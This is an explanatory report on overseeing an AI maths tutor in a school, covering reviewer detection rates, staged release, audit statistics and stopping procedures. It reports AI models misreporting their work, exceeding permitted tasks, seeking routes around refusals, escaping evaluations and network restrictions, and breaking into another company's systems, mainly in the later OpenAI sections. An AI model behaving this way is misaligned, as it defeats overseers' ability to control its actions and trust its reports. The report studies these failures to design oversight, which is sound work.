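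Hossain and colleagues warn that their two models may share errors because both were trained on web text. They also point out that some claims about code have to be tested by running it. Similarly, a program that substitutes x = 6 into the equation checks an algebra answer more reliably than a language model does.

### Narrower scope or permissions

The school can also stop using the tutor for topics it handles badly. Suppose inequalities make up 10% of messages and the tutor gets 11% of those wrong, compared with 1% of all others, for the same 2% error rate overall. If a teacher takes over inequalities, the tutor makes 4,500 errors a year on the remaining topics without any review, about as many as reach students under escalation. The teacher has to spend time on only one topic. This works only if the errors cluster in a topic that the school can identify.

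Limits on tools work in a similar way. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, an agent may by default read files and edit the user's project without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because doing so could alter the agent's own permissions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds the same idea in OpenAI's Codex, which interrupts the user only when an operation would reach outside an isolated workspace. People then see fewer requests, and each is more likely to matter.

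Many people who work with agents seem to want such limits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 software developers what would make them give their agents more autonomy. In more than half of the responses, developers asked for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible.

But permissions tend to widen over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run shell commands without asking, and many of these rules permit almost anything. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that an agent can also stay within its permissions and still exceed its task. For example, a tutoring agent allowed to message a student could message her at midnight. Agents typically look for another way to finish the job when someone refuses their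 request, so blocking only the obvious route may not be enough.

### A person who leads while the AI advises

In the last arrangement, a human tutor runs the session and the AI makes suggestions that the student never sees directly. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a randomised trial with 783 tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6. The students attended schools in a large district in the southern United States, and most came from low-income families.

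When a student made a mistake, a tutor with access to the tool could press a button to get three suggested replies. The tutor could edit them, ask for new ones or choose another teaching strategy. The researchers based the suggestions on how experienced teachers explained their reasoning while responding to mistakes.

| Students who passed the test at the end of a lesson | Tutor alone | Tutor with access to Tutor CoPilot |
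|---|---|---|
| All tutors | 62% | 66% |
| Lower-rated tutors | 56% | 65% |
| Less experienced tutors | 61% | 68% |

Students of lower-rated tutors who had the tool did at least as well as students of higher-rated tutors who didn't. Tutors with access asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave generic encouragement less often. The tool costs about $20 per tutor per year.

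These figures compare tutors who had access to the tool, whether or not they used it, with tutors who didn't have access. The researchers estimate that using the tool raised the pass rate by 14 percentage points. Together, the two estimates imply that tutors used it in about three sessions in ten. Some tutors complained that its suggestions were "too smart" for the students and needed simplifying.

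The trial found no significant improvement in end-of-year mathematics scores, but it was poorly suited to detecting one because it lasted less than two months and students switched between tutors with and without the tool. Students didn't rate tutors who had the tool any higher either.

This arrangement can catch every class of failure in what the tutor says, because a person reads the student's messages and decides what to write. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* notes that tutors in the Google and Eedi trial got one draft to approve or edit, whereas Tutor CoPilot's users chose among three. A tired tutor can approve a single draft without thinking, but a tutor who ignores Tutor CoPilot still has to write a reply. The pass rates don't show how often tutors sent a wrong suggestion, so this advantage over approval is plausible but unproven.

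A person who leads can also fail to use an AI's good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. The bigger drawback for schools is that they still have to pay a tutor for every session. Tutor CoPilot may let a school use less experienced tutors, but it doesn't help a school with no tutors.

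### How many errors people catch

Most organisations that deploy agents depend on people to notice errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. But experiments show that people often catch far fewer than 80% of errors.

The medical evidence concerns automation bias, or trusting machines too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

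| Radiologists | Correct when the AI's rating was correct | Correct when the AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made their diagnoses significantly less accurate than they were without AI. A reviewer who reads a plausible but false explanation may therefore do worse than a teacher who works out the answer herself.

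People also fail to act when a machine raises no alarm. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these omission errors. A teacher who relies on safeguarding alerts may overlook a worrying message that didn't trigger one.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied errors that nothing draws attention to. They gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed just 28 of the 71 defects (39%). In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

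Anthropic found the lowest detection rate when it had 1,053 paid testers work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The company's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic sells the agent and used the study to justify removing most permission requests, so the results need independent confirmation. The testers also worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. By the study's published counts, people refused only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands the checker missed, so the commands that got past the checker were especially hard for people to catch too. A human reviewer added after an automated checker may therefore catch much less than the two separate detection rates suggest.

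These detection rates change the comparison between full review and escalation considerably:

| Detection rate | Residual rate if people review everything | Residual rate if they review the least confident 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (assumed for the school) | 0.40% | 0.88% |
| 39% (silent programming defects) | 1.21% | 1.45% |
| 13.6% (dangerous commands) | 1.73% | 1.81% |

If reviewers caught 13.6% of errors, the school would spend £125,000 a year to reduce the error rate from 2% to 1.73%. A mathematics teacher would probably catch a much larger share of errors in algebra. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, detection ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so the school can't use a rate from another field and has to measure how well its own reviewers catch the tutor's errors.

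### Approving without checking

People often approve agents' actions without looking closely. In Wu and colleagues' survey from August and September 2026, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did so more often than others, which suggests that warnings alone won't fix the habit. The sample wasn't representative, and people may underreport their own carelessness.

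Usage records show a similar pattern. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans for whole tasks. People seem to pay more attention to a few meaningful decisions than to hundreds of small ones.

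Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request had shown a command without making its effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, and recommends that each request show whether the user can undo the action.

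New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. A favourable interpretation is that they stopped approving routine steps so that they could watch for unusual ones. That can work for a programmer who sees the results on her screen, but a school can't rely on it if the adult in the room doesn't see the conversation.

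### Why a better agent can have a worse supervisor

As an agent improves, reviewers get less practice at spotting errors and have less reason to expect them. Lisanne Bainbridge described a version of this problem in the 1980s, in which people who only supervise a machine lose the experience they need to step in when it fails. She called it one of the "ironies of automation."

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched cluttered images for a tool, much as airport staff search luggage for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

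The same may be true of reviewing an agent's work. In Anthropic's study, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 if the agent did one task correctly in between. These samples are very small, but the results suggest that the alertness a failure produces may not last long.

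A better agent can therefore leave students worse off. If the school's tutor's error rate falls from 2% to 1% and the detection rate stays at 80%, the residual rate falls from 0.4% to 0.2%. But if the reviewers relax and catch only half the errors, the residual rate rises to 0.5%. The improvement helps students only if the detection rate stays above 60%.

This strengthens the case for escalation. When reviewers read every message, one in fifty contains an error. When they read only the fifth the agent is least confident about, about one in fourteen does, so they have more reason to stay alert. If they caught 60% of the errors they saw under full review and 80% under escalation, errors would remain in 0.8% of all messages under full review and 0.88% under escalation, but full review would cost the school five times as much.

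### Keeping reviewers alert

Planting errors is the most practical remedy because it also measures the detection rate. Exam boards do this with pre-marked answers, and airports project images of weapons onto X-rays of luggage. The school can add drafts with planted errors to the reviewers' queue. The software must hold back every planted draft, even if the reviewer approves it, and send the student the original.

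If the real error rate is 0.2% and the school plants errors in another 2% of drafts, reviewers see about eleven times as many errors for 2% more work. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the school can be fairly confident that they catch between 71% and 87% of errors of that kind. The planted errors should come from mistakes the tutor has made.

Telling reviewers what they missed may help too. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they caught rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part of the improvement. Participants remained just as confident when they were wrong, so the school shouldn't judge the quality of a review by the reviewer's confidence. Time spent on the review was a better sign, because participants spent 10.8 minutes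 on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

Rotation has some support from aviation research. In a 1996 flight-simulation experiment, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had participants do an automated monitoring task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards the participants were better at noticing when the automation failed. A school could have each reviewer spend part of the week tutoring without the AI. The drop in Anthropic's study is also a reason to keep shifts short, though the company didn't test whether a break restores attention.

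Asking the AI to explain itself is less promising. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

### Matching the arrangement to the failure

The school can oversee different parts of the tutor's work in different ways. The tutor makes about 10,000 decisions a year about whether a student moves on, only 2% of the number of messages and few enough for a person to make each one. For safeguarding, the school can't wait for the tutor to report uncertainty. For permissions, removing the tutor's access is safer than asking a busy person to refuse requests for it.

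| Class of failure | Main arrangement | What to add | What not to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Check every draft with a separate program or model, and escalate the least confident drafts | Give a teacher the topics on which the tutor keeps failing | The tutor's confidence where it has learned a false rule |
| Poor teaching | Have a person lead while the AI advises | Have a teacher approve the plan for each unit | Approval of single messages |
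| Wrong consequential decision | Have a named member of staff decide, with the tutor's evidence | Have staff record their own view before they see the tutor's suggestion | A button that accepts the tutor's suggestion |
| Safeguarding failure | Send worrying messages to the safeguarding lead through a separate filter | Plant test disclosures to check both the filter and the staff | Escalation by the tutor's own confidence |
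| Action outside permissions | Remove the login or tool that makes the action possible | Require approval for the few actions that cross the boundary | Approval of every routine action |

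## Releasing an agent in stages and withdrawing it

The school can relax supervision as evidence about the tutor accumulates, and tighten it again when something goes wrong. Utah's prescription pilot relaxes supervision after a set number of patients. The school should instead write down in advance the results the tutor must achieve before supervision is relaxed further, and keep supervision at its current level until the tutor achieves them.

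### Four stages

At first, a human tutor teaches while the AI tutor writes drafts that nobody sends. In the second stage, a person approves every message. In the third, a person sees only the escalated messages, and in the last, staff only carry out audits. The numbers below suit the example school, and another school could reasonably choose different ones.

| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the tutor back a stage |
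|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | Errors in at most 20 of 1,000 drafts | Nothing, since a tutor that fails stays here |
| Every message approved | At most 10 factual errors in 3,000 drafts that would have skipped review; 600 test disclosures, none missed by both tutor and filter; reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors | Errors in more than 5% of a week's drafts |
| Only escalated cases seen | At most 10 factual errors in 3,000 escalated drafts, marked before anyone edits them; poor teaching in no more sessions than with human tutors | An alarm on the error score described below, or more escalated drafts than reviewers can read |
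| Audits alone | None, as this is the last stage | An alarm on the same score |

A missed disclosure or an action outside the tutor's permissions stops it at any stage while staff investigate.

A tutor with a true error rate of 0.6%, the school's threshold, has a 3% chance of making 10 errors or fewer in 3,000 drafts, compared with 96% for a tutor with a rate of 0.2%. Marking all 3,000 drafts costs £750 each time.

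OpenAI did something similar to the first stage on a much larger scale. To forecast how GPT-6 Astra would behave, it ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. In tutoring, the student replies to the human tutor and never to the agent's draft, so this stage is a poor check of whole sessions, though it works well for single replies.

The step from escalation to audits alone is the riskiest, because it releases the tutor's lowest-confidence drafts. In the earlier example, the tutor's error rate was 2% overall but 7% in the lowest-confidence fifth of drafts, which is more than ten times the threshold. Many tutors will never meet the condition for this step, and the school can leave them at the escalation stage for years.

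### Different tasks at different stages

The tutor can be at different stages for different tasks. By spring, the school might only audit its explanations of fractions, have it escalate uncertain drafts about linear equations, and require staff approval for every message about inequalities. Staff would still decide which students move on to the next unit, and the tutor would never handle a disclosure of abuse by itself.

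Each permission needs its own evidence. If the course has 20 topics and each needs 3,000 marked drafts, the school has to mark 60,000 drafts, which costs £15,000. It would do better to start with the few topics that students ask about most.

A student can mention danger at home in the middle of any lesson, so the separate filter has to check every message, even on topics where the tutor works alone.

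### What audits find

Over a 40-week school year, the tutor sends about 12,500 messages a week. Reading a random 5% of them, or 625 messages, takes about five hours and costs £156. If 20 of the week's messages contain a failure, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If staff notice only 80% of the failures they read, they will find one in 56% of such weeks.

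A 5% audit is good enough for factual errors, which keep happening. But if the tutor misses two disclosures in a year, the chance that the audit includes either is only about 10%. For rare, severe failures, the school needs a targeted search. Each week, a program can search everything students wrote for possible signs of danger. It can flag more messages than the live filter, since nobody has to respond within minutes. If it flags 125 messages a week, one person can read them in about an hour. If it finds 70% of the disclosures that the tutor missed, the chance of finding at least one of the two rises to 91%. The 70% is invented, but the school can measure the real figure with planted disclosures.

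The search can't replace the random sample, because messages chosen for looking suspicious don't show how often the tutor fails overall.

Staff should also read some complete sessions, since a single message rarely shows bad pacing, but they shouldn't read only complete sessions. If all 20 failures fall in two sessions, a random 5% of sessions has only about a 10% chance of including either one, while 625 messages picked at random from all sessions have a 64% chance of including a failure.

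Reports from students are useful, and a button in the app makes them easy to send. But students tend to explain a tutor's mistakes away, so a term without reports is weak evidence that nothing went wrong. Their mathematics teachers may be a better source. A teacher who sees six students make the same odd mistake with brackets has probably found a fault in the tutor that the audit would take weeks to reveal.

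### A running score for errors

The number of errors found in a weekly audit varies by chance, so one bad week is weak evidence that the tutor's error rate has risen. Suppose the tutor made factual errors in 0.2% of messages when the school approved it, and the school wants to detect a rise to 0.6%. The 625 messages audited each week would contain 1.25 errors on average at the lower rate and 3.75 at the higher one, so a week with three errors could occur at either rate.

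A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from successive weeks. E. S. Page, a British statistician, proposed it in 1954 for industrial inspection. The school starts with a score of 0, and every week it adds the number of errors found and subtracts 2, which is between the two averages. If the result is negative, the score goes back to 0. When the score reaches a set level, here 4, the tutor returns to the previous stage and staff investigate.

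| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 (alarm) |

A lower alarm level catches a real rise in the error rate sooner but causes more false alarms. The averages below assume that errors are independent and that auditors notice all of them.

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms if the rate stays at 0.2% | Time to an alarm if the rate rises to 0.6% | Errors sent in that time |
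|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 135 |
| 4 | 139 weeks | 2.9 weeks | 215 |
| 6 | About 840 weeks | 4.0 weeks | 300 |

At level 2, the school would send a good tutor back about twice a year, and staff would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. Level 6 would cause a false alarm about once in 21 school years, but would let through 85 more errors than level 4 each time the tutor really got worse. Level 4 seems a fair compromise for algebra mistakes. Auditing more messages would shorten the delay without adding false alarms.

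A school that finds the score awkward to use can instead send the tutor back after any week with five errors. That rule works almost as well here, with a false alarm every 110 weeks and an average delay of 3.1 weeks.

Careless auditors find fewer errors, which keeps the score low. This is a reason to plant errors in the audit too, to check whether auditors catch them. The score is not useful for missed disclosures or actions outside the tutor's permissions, because the school should act on the first one.

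### The version OpenAI held back

A new version can be better at most things and worse at staying within its permissions. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some internal tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

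According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra had become less likely to give up on a task, but it sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence against staying within scope. An AI tutor with the same problem might keep looking for a good example even if that meant opening another student's file.

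OpenAI had tested the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, using a test based on an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that, when given difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and judged its successor unfit for release less than four weeks later.

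OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review by thezvi, quotes the company's safety report. According to that report, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have solved that problem completely. A school that uses such a model should check the tutor's session reports against the transcripts, because a report might say that a student finished a unit but omit that she never solved a problem on her own.

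OpenAI deserves some credit for withholding a more capable product. But press accounts of the decision mention a "bar" without giving a failure rate, so a buyer can't tell how far GPT-6.1 fell below it or how far GPT-6.2 exceeded it.

### What requires a new test

| Change | Why the old results may not hold | Where the tutor restarts |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Any class of failure may have become more common | Drafts only, for all tasks |
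| New prompt | The tutor may give answers away sooner or explain too little | Approval of every message |
| New age group | Younger students word their questions and disclosures differently | Approval of every message, for those students |
| New subject | A tutor can teach algebra well and chemistry badly | Drafts only, for that subject |

OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, a list of the company's safety reports, includes an update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna dated 7 October and another to Luna dated 29 October. A supplier's tutor that always used the latest version of Luna would have changed twice in just over three weeks. The school's contract should therefore keep the same version for at least a term, except for urgent fixes, and require notice of any change.

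The school can shorten the first stage by sending past students' messages to the new version overnight and marking the replies. It can also ask the tutor the same 40 questions every week to detect changes that the supplier didn't announce.

Prompts need retesting when the model changes, because the same instruction can affect another model differently. OpenAI advises developers moving to GPT-6.2 Astra to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", since the new model writes more briefly by default, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. An AI tutor still told to be concise might skip steps in its explanations.

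With the same release, OpenAI's system began discarding the model's reasoning from earlier parts of a conversation if an app edits them. A tutoring app might make such an edit whenever a reviewer corrects a draft. The model could then behave differently while a reviewer approves its drafts than it does later, when nobody corrects them.

The supplier's own tests are a starting point for checking how an agent responds to different age groups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a separate section on replies to users under 18. That range includes both seven-year-olds and students about to leave school, so the supplier's tests can't replace testing the agent with the words that the school's own students use.

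### Who can stop the tutor

Any teacher should be able to stop the tutor for her own class, and the safeguarding lead or a deputy should be able to stop it for the whole school. Only the head teacher should be able to restart it, after reading the record of what happened. Stopping should be easier than restarting because a mistaken stop usually means losing a lesson, while a mistaken restart can repeat the harm. If the head championed the purchase, a governor should also agree to the restart.

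An alarm helps only if someone acts on it quickly. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The example tutor would send about 1,000 messages in that time on a school day. Students also use it in the evening, when the staff are at home. If the filter flags a message and no adult responds within a few minutes, the app should automatically pause that student's lesson and show her whom to call.

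The conditions for restarting an agent should specify what has to change, not just a date. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and then continued smaller work under stricter controls. OpenAI says it restarted its large run on 28 August, after setting new safety and security requirements. The escape on 20 September came three weeks later, so the new requirements had not closed every gap. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI then resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. The equivalent for a school is to remove the tutor's login to the record system before restarting the tutor, instead of adding a sentence to its prompt.

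Wang and colleagues point out that an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat actions it already completed, including payments. A restored tutor might email the same parents twice or change a mark again, so someone should check what it had already done.

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to recognise the limits of their control over agents. For example, a school can switch the app off, but only the supplier can restore last month's model or warn the other schools that use it.

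### What students do when it stops

When the AI tutor is switched off, the example school has 1,250 sessions a week to replace. Human tutors would cost about £1,250 a week at the Google and Eedi trial's rate of £1.00 per session, but the school is unlikely to find enough of them by the next morning. A more realistic fallback is a set of exercises with pre-written hints, which students have already practised using, and a mathematics teacher who can take over timetabled lessons. Students who are mid-session should see a short message that explains what is happening and names someone who can help.

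Teachers also need a readable copy of each student's record, kept outside the tutor's system. They should treat this copy with caution, since a mistake in the records may be why the tutor was stopped.

The school should rehearse withdrawing the AI tutor and using the fallback for one day each term. If the rehearsal goes badly, staff will hesitate to stop the tutor in a real emergency, so the school shouldn't let it work with audits as the only oversight until the fallback works.

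### Recording incidents

Staff should record every severe failure, alarm and stop, as well as any serious failure that a reviewer caught in time. Wang and colleagues designed a record for failed agent runs that traces where a fault began, how it spread, who noticed it, what they did and what the consequences were. A school can use a shorter version with:

- the model version, prompt and stage at the time;
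- the full transcript and any changes to the student's record;
- when the failure began, when someone noticed it and how, and when the tutor stopped;
- every student who may have received the same wrong message;
- what staff corrected, and who approved the restart.

Investigators can easily misidentify where a fault began. In 37 of 88 runs, Wang and colleagues traced the fault to an earlier step than the one human annotators had marked as decisive, although the two labels mark slightly different things. If the tutor moves a student on to simultaneous equations in March before she can solve linear ones, the cause may be a wrong entry in her record from January. An investigator who reads only the March session would miss it.

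The list of affected students matters because updating the model doesn't correct what they have already learned. If the agent told 40 students that −2(x − 3) equals −2x − 6, a teacher has to correct the mistake with all 40.

Transcripts can contain very private information. The school should keep details of a disclosure in its safeguarding file, put only a reference in the incident record, and remove students' names before sharing a record with the supplier or other schools. The supplier should have to report faults to the school within a set number of days. Australia waited 83 days for OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.
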